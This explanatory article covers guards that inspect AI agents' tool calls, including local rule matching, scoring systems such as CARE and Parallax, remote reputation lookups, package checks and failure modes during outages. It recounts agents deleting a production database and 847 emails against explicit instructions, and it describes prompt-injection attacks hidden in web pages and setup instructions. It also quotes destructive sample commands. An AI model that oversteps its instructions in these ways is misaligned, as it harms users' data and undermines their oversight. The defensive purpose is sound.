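# Local pattern matching and remote reputation lookups for guarding AI agents: what each catches, and what should happen when the network fails

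## What a guard on an AI agent checks, and when

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task for a person by taking actions as well as writing answers. The model produces only text, so to act, it writes a request in a fixed format, called a **tool call**. The software around the model, called the host, carries out the request by running a command, fetching a web page, writing a file or starting another program. The host passes the result back to the model, which writes its next request, and the loop runs until the task ends. Claude Code and Cursor, two assistants for programmers, and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, all work this way, generally with the permissions of the person who started them.

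A **guard** is software that inspects an agent's tool calls and can stop them before they run. It can use **local rules**, which are patterns or heuristics stored on the machine, and **reputation lookups**, which query a remote service that keeps records of malicious links, packages and files. When the network fails, only the local rules keep working. How much protection the user loses depends on which dangers each method can detect.

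### Why the check comes before the action

Much of computer security works after the event, when people find problems in the logs that software has collected and repair the damage. This works poorly for agents because many of their actions cannot be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger or deleting a folder that has no backup. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents while they run, therefore puts the check at the moment when a decision becomes an action.

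Agents also act fast, and instructions to the model do not reliably restrain them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes the PocketOS incident, in which a Cursor agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, although it could list the safety rules it was breaking. Křoustek (2026), in *Gen Agent Trust Hub Introduces Agent Detection and Response*, reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before it touched her email. During a long session, the agent compressed its memory to keep going and lost the instruction. It deleted 847 emails, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. These are anecdotes, and Křoustek works for a company that makes guards, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happen. But they show that a rule in the model's instructions can fail without warning, which is the reason to have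 a check outside the model.

Vetting an agent's plugins before installation is not enough either. Křoustek points out that an attacker can still exploit a plugin with a valid signature through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the agent will follow them. An agent can also invent a package name, and attackers register such names and publish malware under them.

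### Five example actions

The differences between the checks are easiest to follow on concrete cases:

- **Action A:** the agent runs a command that deletes the user's home directory, the folder that holds that person's files.
- **Action B:** the agent fetches a known phishing page, a fake login form that a reputation service already has on record.
- **Action C:** the agent installs a package (a bundle of other people's code from a public registry) whose publisher released it two hours ago, under a name one letter off that of a popular package.
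- **Action D:** the agent uploads a file of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to a reputable file host.
- **Action E:** the agent runs the project's own tests, which is harmless and which a coding agent does many times a day.

The evidence of danger is different in each case. For the deletion (A), it is in the text of the command. For the phishing page (B), it is in someone else's records, since the address may look like any other. For the lookalike package (C), it is the package's age and name, and for the upload (D), it is the combination of an ordinary destination and a file that should not go there. The test run (E) should be allowed, and it is in the list because a guard that blocked everything would handle the other four correctly but be useless.

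### One tool call through Sage

*Sage* is an open-source guard from Gen Digital, the company behind the antivirus brands Norton and Avast. It has more than 200 detection rules, according to the launch post, *Introducing Sage* (2026), and Norton has since built the same engine into a consumer product, Safe AI. Suppose an agent with Sage installed is about to add the lookalike package (C) to a project. It writes a tool call with an ordinary install command.

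The host first has to pass that call to the guard through a hook, a point in its loop where it pauses and lets outside code run. Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw now have hooks, according to Resilient Cyber. On OpenClaw, Sage receives shell commands, file reads, file writes and edits, patches, and web fetches, according to *Gen Sage*, Gen Digital's page for the plugin in the public registry ClawHub. A guard cannot check calls that the host does not pass to it. For example, that list does not include a call to a separate mail tool to delete email.

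What a guard can check depends on what the host reports. *Introducing AARTS* (Křoustek, 2026) presents a draft standard for connecting guards to hosts. One reason it gives for the standard is that platforms report the same package install differently. One platform supplied the package's name, its source and whether the user had requested it. Another supplied only the text of the command, and a third did not report the install at all. On the third platform, Sage would miss the lookalike package however good its rules and lookups were.

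Once Sage has the call, it extracts the **artifacts**, the items it can check: web addresses, commands, file paths, package names and patterns in content. The install command yields at least two, the text of the command and the name of the package. The guard can only look up artifacts it has extracted, so if it fails to recognise an address inside a long command, the reputation service never receives a query about that address.

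Exceptions and a cache can reduce the guard's work. Users can write exceptions, which are patterns that Sage should always allow (the allowlist) or always deny. The cache stores earlier results. Gen Digital does not say where in the sequence Sage applies them, but both make most sense before the checks. A cached result saves time only if Sage looks it up before sending a new query, and an allowlist entry helps only if it prevents a warning. However, a careless allowlist entry or an outdated result can also make Sage skip a check that would have found a threat.

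If neither shortcut applies, the checks run in parallel. The local rules compare the command with patterns for threats such as destructive commands, credential exposure and disguised code. Sage sends any web address to a reputation service. For packages, it checks the public registry to see whether the package exists and how old it is, and looks up the package's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with a file reputation service. Norton's *FAQ* on Safe AI describes cases almost identical to actions A, B and C and assigns each to a layer. The local rules stop the deletion of the home directory, the reputation lookup stops the phishing page, and the package check flags the two-hour-old lookalike as a likely attack. These are the vendor's examples of what each layer is for, and they don't include measured detection rates.

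Accounts differ on what Sage sends off the machine. Gen Digital says that Sage sends only web addresses and package hashes to its reputation services, and that commands, file content and source code stay local. Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer* says it sends hashes of the addresses instead. Norton also lists package names sent to the public registries, plugin fingerprints, and a version check at the start of each session. ClawHub's *Security audit* of the plugin marks it "suspicious" because the registry's scanners report that details of tool calls and files from some plugin folders may go to an external service without clear approval. The audit does not allege malicious intent, and a scanner's warning does not prove that data was sent. Users with strict privacy needs should treat the statement that commands stay local as the vendor's unverified claim until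 somebody has checked the traffic.

Finally, the guard issues a verdict, which the host enforces, and writes an entry in an audit log. After an outage, the log could show which actions ran without a lookup, if the guard recorded the lookup result as missing.

### How several results become one verdict

A **verdict** is the guard's decision on a tool call. Sage has three verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, "ask" holds it until the user approves or rejects it, and "deny" blocks it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* argues that when the context is insufficient or contradictory, the system should do something close to "ask" and suspend the action until it has more assurance, rather than risk wrongly allowing or denying it.

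Each layer of Sage produces a signal with a confidence score, and each local rule has its own score and severity. A decision engine combines the signals. According to Norton, the result is "allow" if there is no threat, "ask" if something is suspicious, and "deny" if a threat is confirmed. Neither Norton's FAQ nor Gen's product page gives the formula or the cut-offs, but the cut-offs clearly change with the settings. Norton's "Selective" level blocks only high-confidence threats, "Balanced" blocks risky and suspicious actions, and "Strict" blocks everything potentially risky. Sage's presets are called relaxed, balanced and paranoid.

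Suppose a guard denies an action at a confidence of 0.9 or more and asks the user at 0.6 up to 0.9. If the package check returns 0.8 for the lookalike package (C), the guard asks the user. A stricter preset might lower the threshold for denial to 0.75, and the guard would then block the package on the same evidence.

The guard then needs an order of precedence for layers that disagree, and the usual one is deny over ask over allow. *Item 40*, a chapter of an independent guide to Claude Code, says the host checks permission rules in this order and applies the first match. Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), a design record on policies for agents, cites the same principle from XACML, an established standard for access rules, which calls it "deny-overrides". Gen does not publish an order for Sage on its product page, but its promise to block confirmed threats automatically would mean little if a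 clean result from one layer could cancel a confirmed threat from another.

In mathematical terms, rank the verdicts as allow = 0, ask = 1 and deny = 2. The merged verdict is then the maximum:

merged verdict = max(verdict of check 1, verdict of check 2, …, verdict of check *n*)

Taking the maximum of the checks' scores works better than averaging them, because a check that finds nothing can't lower the score from one that finds something. If the package check returns 0.8 and the local rules return 0 because they found nothing odd in the install command, the average is 0.4 and the guard lets the package through. With the maximum, an additional check can make the guard stricter but never more lenient, so each check adds its own false alarms as well as its detections.

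Taking the maximum also has a weakness during outages, because a failed lookup leaves the merged verdict unchanged, just as a clean result does. In the example, the lookalike package moves from "ask" to "allow" because a server was down. A careful guard therefore needs a separate value, **unknown**, for a check it could not complete. Unknown is not a verdict, so the guard still has to decide how to proceed. According to Norton, Sage continues with its local rules alone.

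### Reputation lookups and remote model judges

Some guards also consult a **remote model judge**, a language model reached over the network that reads a proposed action and assesses whether it is dangerous. Microsoft's description of a control layer for agents lists judges, classifiers and other services as sources of facts for the final decision.

A judge and a reputation lookup both need a connection, but they use different information. The lookup checks an existing record, so it can reliably identify the phishing page (B) if somebody has reported it, but will find nothing if the page went up ten minutes ago. A judge has no such record, and the address of a well-made phishing page may contain no sign of fraud. It can, however, assess an action that nobody has recorded. For the upload of credentials (D), a lookup on the file host correctly reports a reputable site, but a judge with access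 to the command and the user's request could infer that the user never wanted those credentials to leave the machine. This requires sending the judge far more information than an address or a hash. Its answer is also an inference, so it can be wrong even when it has all the information it needs.

### Errors, failures and outages

A **false negative** is a dangerous action that the guard lets through, such as deleting the home directory (A) with no warning. A **false positive** is a harmless action that the guard stops or flags, such as the test run (E). Lowering the threshold for asking or denying reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

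Both terms describe a check that ran and gave the wrong answer. When a check does not run, the guard can **fail open**, which lets the action proceed, or **fail closed**, which stops it. Sage fails open on its own errors because, as Gen Digital puts it, security "should never break your workflow". Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* fails closed, returning a deny when its runtime has an error. Under the draft standard AARTS, the host allows the action and logs the failure if the guard crashes or takes too long, but denies the action if the guard needs to ask the user and no user is there to answer. Křoustek defends failing open for developer tools, where delay matters, but concedes that companies will want to revisit that default.

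A guard can lose one check without crashing entirely. If the reputation service stops answering, the local rules still run, so a guard that fails open on the lookup can still deny the deletion of the home directory. A guard's **degraded mode** is the set of rules it follows while one or more of its checks are unavailable. A guard may also keep a **local copy** of remote threat data, downloaded in advance, so that it can answer some queries without the service.

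How much a missing lookup matters depends on what else has failed. In a **partial outage**, the guard cannot reach the reputation service, but the agent can still use the rest of the internet to open the phishing page, install the lookalike package and upload the credentials. In a **total outage**, the machine has no network connection, so the agent cannot reach the phishing page or the file host, and an agent whose model runs on a distant server cannot produce new tool calls. A command that is already running, or an agent whose model runs on the machine itself, can still delete the home directory.

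## Local rules: matching patterns in commands, files and content

In a thorough local check of a tool call, the guard normalises the text, splits a compound command into its parts, matches the parts against patterns, weighs the context, computes a score and returns a verdict. Simpler guards skip some of these steps.

### What a rule contains

Each Sage rule includes an identifier, a severity, a confidence score and the pattern it matches, according to Avast, which offers Sage in Avast One as AI Agent Protection. Severity is how much harm the action could do, and confidence is how likely a match is to be a real threat. A rule that matched every folder deletion would have high severity but low confidence, because developers often delete folders. Gen Digital keeps the rules in YAML files, a plain-text format for structured data, so people can audit or add rules without changing the program's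 code.

Other guards use different fields. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents a security design for agents and an open-source implementation. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for shell commands, the typed instructions that a computer's command line runs. The table shows one rule from each.

| Field | Rule in Parallax | Rule in CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `block_sensitive_system_paths` | `SE-P-103` |
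| Pattern | Reading, writing or deleting anything in `~/.ssh` or `~/.aws`, or the file `/etc/shadow` | Copying files from one computer to another |
| Severity | Every match means deny | A threat family instead of a severity |
| Confidence | None | 0.75, after weighting by the rule's source |

The Parallax rule protects login keys, cloud credentials and the system's password file. An agent rarely has a good reason to touch these, so an absolute rule is reasonable. Developers copy files between computers every day, so in CARE a match on file copying only adds to a total score.

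### Preparing the text

The same command can take many forms, so rewriting it can defeat a rule that looks only for particular text. Guards therefore **normalise** the text first, converting variants into one standard form. CARE removes wrappers around a command, standardises its quoting and decodes encoded text in a single pass, without running anything. It also keeps the original, so later steps can match either version. Parallax replaces variables and aliases with their values. The open-source program *zagens-cli 0.8.3* splits a command into words and rejoins them, so that odd spacing does not stop a permitted command from matching its rule.

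Normalisation cannot recover the meaning of every command, so a guard needs a policy for commands it cannot interpret. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that asks the user about input that looks deliberately disguised instead of guessing what it means.

The guard should next split compound commands so that it can judge each command separately. For example, `npm test && rm -rf ~` runs a project's tests (action E) and, if they pass, deletes the home directory (action A). GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes how to do this for Bash, a widely used shell. The parser divides the text into segments, skips words that belong to the shell's grammar, takes the command name from each segment and returns the names in order without duplicates.

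Parsing also helps a guard tell a command from text that mentions one. An earlier version of *bash safety.rs*, a source file from a small open-source project, searched for dangerous phrases anywhere outside quotation marks it could recognise. It wrongly flagged a command that only searched files for "cargo publish", the command for releasing a software package. To avoid this, the newer version checks individual words in each segment. Its developers use the result to decide which commands can run without a prompt, but they do not treat it as a security boundary.

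Some commands defeat the parser altogether. If CARE cannot parse a command and the text still contains a high-risk word, it denies the command.

### Signatures, regular expressions and allowlists

The simplest pattern is an **exact signature**, which matches one fixed string. Gen Digital supplies one that users can test by running `echo diagmark_cmd_a75bf229`, a command that only prints a made-up word. If Sage blocks the command, the guard is working. An exact signature produces almost no false positives, but it cannot match anything except its own string.

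A **regular expression** describes a set of strings. For example, `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}` matches the letters AKIA followed by sixteen capital letters or digits, which is the format of many access keys for Amazon's cloud. One rule can therefore match keys that nobody has seen before. Sage has patterns for Amazon, OpenAI and GitHub keys, and a guard can apply such patterns to a file's content as well as to a command.

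A local rule can redact a match instead of blocking the action. ClawGuard replaces recognised keys with markers, both in a tool's input before the tool receives it and in its output before the agent reads it. The user can put the real key back when running the finished code. Redaction protects the key even if the destination is unknown, so it would be useful when a reputation service is down.

An **allowlist** of permitted commands reverses the default. With a list of dangerous patterns, anything that matches no pattern goes through. With an allowlist, only listed actions go through. (Sage's allowlist of exceptions does not restrict the agent in this way.)

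ClawGuard combines both methods. It has a blocklist and an allowlist each for commands, files and network destinations. It denies anything on a blocklist, even if the item is also on the allowlist. It allows items that are only on the allowlist and asks the user about items on neither list. If a tool call contains several items, the strictest result applies. For example, ClawGuard would deny an upload of credentials (action D) if the credential file were on its blocklist, even if the program and the file host were both permitted.

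No allowlist covers everything an agent might reasonably do, so the user has to answer many questions. Zhao and colleagues try to reduce them by fitting the rules to the task. Before the agent's first tool call, ClawGuard derives a set of permissions from the user's request, and the user confirms it. The agent can then reach only the files its task requires, not the whole project folder.

### Weighing the context

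Whether a command is dangerous often depends on where it acts. Deleting a folder named `build` is routine inside a software project, but the same command could destroy something valuable elsewhere. CARE therefore receives the command along with the locations of the project and the user's home directory, and works out the full path of each file the command names. It does not receive the user's request or the conversation.

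CARE then scores each path by its sensitivity and by whether the command reads or writes it. Files in the project or in temporary folders score 0. For most system files, reading scores 0.10 and writing 0.70, because programs often read system settings but rarely need to change them. Known locations of secrets score 0.85 for both, since reading a secret can be the first step in leaking it.

CARE also checks a command's arguments. It raises the score of a command that changes file permissions if the new permissions are very broad, and it has similar rules for other programs that can be either harmless or dangerous.

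### Risk scoring in CARE

CARE combines four signals, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.30 × class + 0.30 × path + 0.30 × pattern + 0.10 × structure

- **Class** is the base score for the type of command, plus any additions for its arguments, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Path** is the highest score among the paths in the command.
- **Pattern** is the highest value of source weight × confidence among the rules that match. The weight is 1.00 for rules from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, 0.85 for rules from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, and 0.60 for rules that Liu and colleagues wrote without such a source.
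- **Structure** is the highest severity among warning signs in the way the command is built. An ordinary pipe, which passes one program's output to another, scores only 0.05.

A score below 0.15 means "allow", one from 0.15 up to 0.35 means "warn", and one of 0.35 or more means "deny". The table lists each class's base score and the total for a command with no other warning signs.

| Class of command | Base score | Total if nothing else adds to it | Result |
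|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0.00 | 0.000 | Allow |
| Writing ordinary files | 0.15 | 0.045 | Allow |
| Unmapped (not in CARE's list) | 0.35 | 0.105 | Allow |
| Network fetch | 0.40 | 0.120 | Allow |
| Starting other code | 0.60 | 0.180 | Warn |
| Writing sensitive files | 0.70 | 0.210 | Warn |
| Changing privileges or permissions | 0.75 | 0.225 | Warn |
| Installing something that restarts itself | 0.80 | 0.240 | Warn |
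| Exhausting the machine's resources | 0.85 | 0.255 | Warn |
| Destructive | 1.00 | 0.300 | Warn |

No class reaches the denial threshold by itself. Even a destructive command scores only 0.30 because of the averaging problem described earlier. CARE corrects this with three overrides, which change a warning to a denial if a rule from a public catalogue matches with a weighted confidence of at least 0.80, if a high-risk class scores at least 0.70, or if the command writes to a protected path or touches a secret. CARE passes the remaining warnings to a model judge instructed to deny when in doubt.

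Liu and colleagues work through a harmless example in which a developer copies a finished build to another computer with the program `rsync`. The class is network fetch (0.40), the paths are ordinary (0), the rule for copying between computers matches (0.75), and the structure is plain (0):

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.345

The result is a warning, just short of a denial. No override applies, so the judge checks the command, classifies it as safe and lets it run. Without the judge, CARE treats every warning as a denial and would block the developer's copy.

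The same arithmetic shows how CARE would treat three of the five example actions. If it classes the deletion of the home directory (A) as destructive, the score is at least 0.30, and the override for high-risk classes turns the warning into a denial. An upload of credentials (D) from a known secret location scores 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.375, and CARE denies it. If the credentials were in an ordinary project file, the upload would score 0.12 and CARE would allow it unless a pattern also matched. A test run (E) with a program missing from CARE's list scores 0.105, and CARE allows it.

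### How CARE performed

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of simulated attacks, and RedCode-Exec, a set of attacks for testing coding agents. Most of the safe ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of everyday commands. They tuned CARE on a separate set of 1,313 commands and kept all commands built from the same template in the same set, so that near-copies could not inflate the results.

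| Guard | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| Model judge on every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with model judge | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE caught the same share of dangerous commands with and without the judge. The judge received 23 of the 549 commands and changed the result for three, all harmless `rsync` copies, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.25). The researchers ran the judge, a model with 30 billion parameters, on their own server with four high-end graphics processors. Most users would have to reach such a model over the network. On this test, losing access to it would have caused a few extra interruptions but let no more dangerous commands through.

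The judge reduced protection against harder attacks. Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 attack commands, then ran the ones each guard allowed in an isolated sandbox. With no guard, 74.83% of the commands succeeded. CARE's rules alone cut that to 37.33%, but adding the judge raised it to 52.50% because the judge approved attacks the rules had flagged. The researchers suspect the judge was too lenient because the same model had written the attacks, so a different judge might do better.

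The researchers also removed each signal in turn. The rules caught 42.27% of dangerous commands without the class score, 52.73% without the path score, 60.91% without the 139 patterns and 73.18% without the structure score. The class and path scores, which reflect what a command does and where, therefore contributed more than the patterns, at least on this set of commands. Removing the patterns also cut the share of safe commands blocked from 1.82% to 0.30%.

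Lowering the warning threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 also had a large effect. The rules then caught 96.82% of dangerous commands but blocked 23.10% of safe ones. This is probably because the class scores for unmapped commands (0.105) and network fetches (0.120) fall between the two thresholds, so the lower one stops both even when nothing else about them is suspicious.

Results may well be worse in practice. Of CARE's 139 rules, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, and Atomic Red Team organises its simulated attacks by the same catalogue, so the rules may fit this test unusually well. On three further tests with commands from other sources, CARE's rules blocked between 8.94% and 15.94% of safe commands. Part of the increase is because those tests drew on a pool that deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous. On one of the three tests, built from published exploits, the 22 regular expressions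 did better than CARE's rules, scoring 81.52% against 67.98% on F1, a measure that combines the share of threats caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Published exploits often repeat the same well-known destructive commands, which simple patterns are good at finding.

When most commands are harmless, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 100 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE's rules would catch about 76, miss 24 and stop about 180 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. CARE blocks the command in these cases, but a guard that can ask the user could do that in many of them instead.

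### Tracking sequences of actions

CARE evaluates each command separately, so it cannot detect a harmful plan whose individual steps look ordinary. A **sequence rule** matches several events in order, which requires the guard to keep a record of what the agent did earlier. That record can stay on the machine, so the rule works without the network.

Elastic's *Payload Execution via Shell Pipe Detected by Defend for Containers* is one such rule. It matches when a download program starts and a shell follows within five seconds, if the same parent process started both in the same container (an isolated environment for running software). This can mean that the machine is running code straight from the internet. Elastic wrote the rule for software that monitors programs as they start, whereas an agent guard would apply the same logic to tool calls before they run.

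*Creating rules*, a guide from the vendor Superagent, gives an example closer to the upload of credentials (D). The user asks in plain language for an alert when an agent reads a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and then sends data to an external address, and an assistant converts the request into a YAML rule. The example specifies high severity but no blocking, which is sensible because an agent may read its settings and then contact a web service for an unrelated, legitimate reason.

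Parallax reduces this uncertainty by following the data. When the agent reads a file, Parallax labels the content as public, internal, confidential or restricted, and the label stays with the content. If the agent then tries to send restricted content to the network, Parallax blocks it, however many steps came in between. But Parallax assigns the labels with path rules and content patterns, so a secret that matches none of them does not get the right label.

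### A small classifier on the machine

Besides rules written by people, a guard can run a **classifier**, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. A small classifier works offline once downloaded, but it has no pattern that anyone could read or correct. Sage uses a fine-tuned model alongside its heuristics to find injected instructions in web pages, but Gen Digital does not specify in its description of the plugin whether the model runs on the user's machine.

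According to Fokou, Parallax's fixed policy rules settle the clearest cases in under a millisecond. For many other actions, Parallax runs 37 heuristic rules for known dangerous patterns in parallel with a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. DeBERTa labels the action's text as an injection or as safe, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

Parallax blocks an action if it matches any of the 37 heuristic rules or if the local classifier labels it an injection with a confidence of 0.85 or more. If the classifier labels it an injection with less confidence, Parallax sends the action to a larger language model. In Fokou's tests this was a commercial model reached over the network, so an outage affects only these uncertain cases. The action passes without further review only if it matches no rule and the classifier labels it safe. If the user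 has not installed the classifier, Parallax relies on the heuristic rules and shows one warning at the start of the session.

The classifier currently adds about 1.9 seconds to each action it checks, compared with 0.34 milliseconds for CARE's rules on different hardware. Fokou attributes most of the delay to how Parallax loads the model and expects a planned change to reduce it to less than 50 milliseconds.

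Accuracy is a harder problem. Fokou trained the classifier on a public collection of about 16,000 labelled texts, and it classified 98.8% of the held-out examples correctly. But it learned to separate injected instructions from normal writing, not harmful actions from harmless ones. When Fokou applied it to every type of action, Parallax blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of those errors, all at a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold would not have prevented them. The 37 heuristic rules caused none, but Fokou had added 17 patterns after earlier tests exposed gaps, so a fresh set of actions would test the rules better.

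Parallax's default settings avoid these errors by skipping the classifier for seven types of action, including writing files, sending email and making web requests. The heuristic rules still check these actions, and the larger model then reviews them. With these settings Parallax blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions, but this result depends on the larger model, which is unavailable when the network is down.

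The 98.8% figure may also overstate how well the classifier would handle new attacks. *edge-guard*, a similar detector built on a small version of DeBERTa, caught 99.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when its developer split the data at random, according to its model card. When the developer kept whole datasets out of training, it caught 61.7% on average, and results varied widely across datasets. The card's explanation is that public collections of attacks overlap heavily, so a model can score well by remembering examples it has already seen.

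## Remote lookups: asking a service about a link, package or file

Some dangers can't be detected from the tool call alone, so the guard has to look them up. Examples are the phishing page (action B) and a malicious package or plugin that looks ordinary.

### Checking a web address

Google Safe Browsing is a service that keeps lists of phishing pages and of sites that host malware or unwanted software. Chrome uses it, and Google publishes the protocol, so anyone can follow a lookup in detail. The current version, v5, has a real-time mode. Suppose a guard uses that mode and an agent is about to fetch this address:

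`http://Login.Example.com/bank/../verify//index.html?id=7#top`

The guard first converts the address to a standard form, because the same page's address can be written in many ways. Following the rules in Google's *URLs and Hashing*, it removes the part after `#`, decodes escaped characters, lowercases the host name, resolves `/../` by removing the folder before it, and reduces repeated slashes to one. The result is `http://login.example.com/verify/index.html?id=7`.

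The guard then drops `http://` and combines shorter and longer versions of the host with shorter and longer versions of the path:

```
login.example.com/verify/index.html?id=7
login.example.com/verify/index.html
login.example.com/
login.example.com/verify/
example.com/verify/index.html?id=7
example.com/verify/index.html
example.com/
example.com/verify/
```

These variants let one record cover a page, a folder or a whole site. If Google has listed `example.com/`, every address on that site matches. The protocol uses at most five hosts and six paths, so an address has at most 30 variants.

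For each variant, the guard computes a SHA-256 hash, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. Google's *Real Time Mode* sets out the remaining steps:

1. The guard looks for the hashes in the Global Cache, a downloaded list of sites that are probably harmless. If it finds one, it stops with the result UNSURE and checks the address against a downloaded list of threats instead.
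2. Otherwise, it cuts each hash to its first 4 bytes and looks for these prefixes in a cache of earlier responses. If a current entry contains the full hash of a variant, the result is UNSAFE. If the entry does not contain it, the guard can leave that variant out of the query.
3. It sends the remaining prefixes to Google, whose server returns the full hashes of all known threats that begin with them.
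4. It compares those hashes with its own. A match gives UNSAFE, and no match gives SAFE.
5. If the request fails for any reason, the result is UNSURE.

According to *Method*, Google's reference page for this query, the server also returns the type of threat, such as malware or social engineering (which includes phishing). A match can have extra attributes. One of them, CANARY, means the client should not act on the match, so a guard that ignored the attributes would produce false positives.

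Each response has an expiry time, which applies to every prefix in the query, including those with no match. If the response is empty, the client may extend the time to as much as 24 hours. A guard that used the full 24 hours could treat a phishing page as clean for almost a day after Google listed it.

SAFE only means that Google has no record of a threat at that address. UNSURE can mean either that the site is probably harmless because it is in the Global Cache, or that the guard could not check it because the request failed. In both cases the protocol falls back on the downloaded threat list, which is reasonable for a browser. But a guard should record failed requests separately as unknown, because a log entry of "UNSURE" does not show whether the site was popular or unchecked. Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode* is for clients that keep no lists and query every address not in their own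 cache. It returns only SAFE or UNSAFE, so a guard using that mode would have to track failures itself.

A list of dangerous sites also does not help when the address itself reveals private information. An agent that follows injected instructions may load a link that contains details from the conversation. OpenAI uses a different remote check for this, which verifies that the exact link is public and that somebody has seen it before. If it cannot verify the link, it warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. Unlike a blocklist, this check triggers a warning for any address with no record. It is only meant to prevent such leaks, so a phishing page that is already public could pass it.

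### Checking a package

A package check usually begins with the public registry that distributes the package. For coding agents, the main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. According to Norton, Sage checks a package's existence, age, version and integrity there.

If the name does not exist, the agent has probably misspelled or invented it. The installation would fail anyway, so the check is mainly useful because it lets the guard keep the name out of the project's files. If the name stayed there, an attacker could register it, and a later installation could fetch the attacker's package.

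A missing name can also be a false alarm. *ghostpkg*, a checker on PyPI, once blocked the project file of pydantic, a popular Python library, because it listed `pydantic-docs`. That package is not on PyPI because the project takes it from its own code repository. Companies have a similar problem with private registries, which often serve public and private packages from the same address. ghostpkg now skips entries from such registries because it cannot distinguish the private packages from the public ones.

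The lookalike package (action C) was released two hours ago, so checking that it exists won't catch it. The guard can also compare its name with a list of popular packages and count the single-letter changes between them, called the **edit distance**. The lookalike is one change away from a popular name, but so are some legitimate packages, such as `react` and `preact`, two widely used JavaScript packages. A similar name is therefore much stronger evidence of impersonation if the package is also new.

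The guard can also look up the hash of the package file. Sage takes this hash from the registry, according to Gen Digital's *Privacy*, the data policy in Sage's code repository. A match with known malware is strong evidence because two different files practically never share a SHA-256 hash. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the file is safe, since changing a single byte gives the file a new hash and a package that is two hours old may have no record.

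Some services combine these checks into a filter on installations. Replit's *Package Firewall* blocks malicious and compromised packages before their code reaches the user's app. It is on by default for the Replit coding agent and uses data from the security company Socket. In an example from Replit's documentation, it blocks `form-data` because of a known vulnerability. A vulnerability is usually a mistake in legitimate code, so a guard should tell the user whether a malware record or a vulnerability record caused the block.

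A name check can examine the wrong package if the agent installs from somewhere other than the public registry. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested seven models in four coding agents on twelve scenarios, each with an attack hidden in a project's ordinary setup instructions. The agents installed from untrusted registries and hidden package indexes almost unconditionally. A PyPI lookup could then return a clean record for a package the agent won't install. The same models recognised the attacks when the researchers asked them to look. A short security prompt, combined with a hook that verified names, sources and versions before any code ran, closed most of the gap.

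*YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, describes another such hook, by Bagmar and Saraf. It blocks the installation of misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable Python packages. It caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios, which is a good result, but the test was very small and the hook's designers wrote it themselves.

Their hook checks only install commands, but an agent can also add a package by writing its name and version into the project's **manifest**, the file that lists the packages the project needs. Some systems, such as GitHub Actions (which runs automated jobs for software projects), have no install command. The YUL tool therefore checks the manifest when the agent writes it. A guard that already inspects file writes, as Sage does, could also extract package names from them.

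### Package names that models invent

Security researchers call registering invented package names **slopsquatting**. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) is the newest measurement of how often models invent such names. It collected 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from five leading 2026 models and checked the package names against the live registries in two independent ways.

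Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. These rates are about the same as those of commercial models in 2024, so two years of better models have not solved the problem. The rates describe code that models wrote, so they do not show how often an agent would install an invented package.

All five models invented the same 104 names. An earlier version of the paper reported 127, but 26 entries on that list were correct import statements in which the imported name differs from the package name. For example, Python code imports `yaml`, but the package is called PyYAML. A guard that takes package names from source code could flag harmless code for the same reason.

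Attackers have registered few of these names so far. About 1% had an owner within six months. The researchers accidentally left their list public for those six months, so they could test whether publishing it helped attackers. People registered published and unpublished names at the same rate, and the 95% confidence interval rules out publication increasing the rate by more than 2.5 percentage points.

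Still, at least 23 of the names had hosted malware that the registries later removed, and someone registered another name with malware after the researchers had run the models. The existence check therefore catches most invented names but misses those an attacker has already registered, which are the only ones that can do immediate harm. To catch those, the guard needs to check the release's age and reputation.

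### Waiting before installing a new release

Package managers, the programs that download and install packages, can now refuse releases below a minimum age. According to Pareto Security's *Package managers delay new releases (Windows)*, adding `min-release-age=7` to npm's settings file excludes releases less than seven days old in npm 11.14.0 or later. StepSecurity, a security vendor, has a similar "cooldown" check that fails if a proposed change to a project adds a release that is too recent, and passes without further edits once the release is old enough.

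An age check needs to look at the release, which can be much newer than the package. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the malware arrives as a new version of a package that people have trusted for years, so only the release date looks unusual. Aikido, another vendor, reports that the malicious code in every major incident it flagged in 2025 first appeared in a newly published release. One of those incidents was the Shai Hulud campaign, which hit npm in September and November. Norton describes Sage as flagging "suspiciously new packages", so it is unclear whether Sage would also flag a two-hour-old version of an old package.

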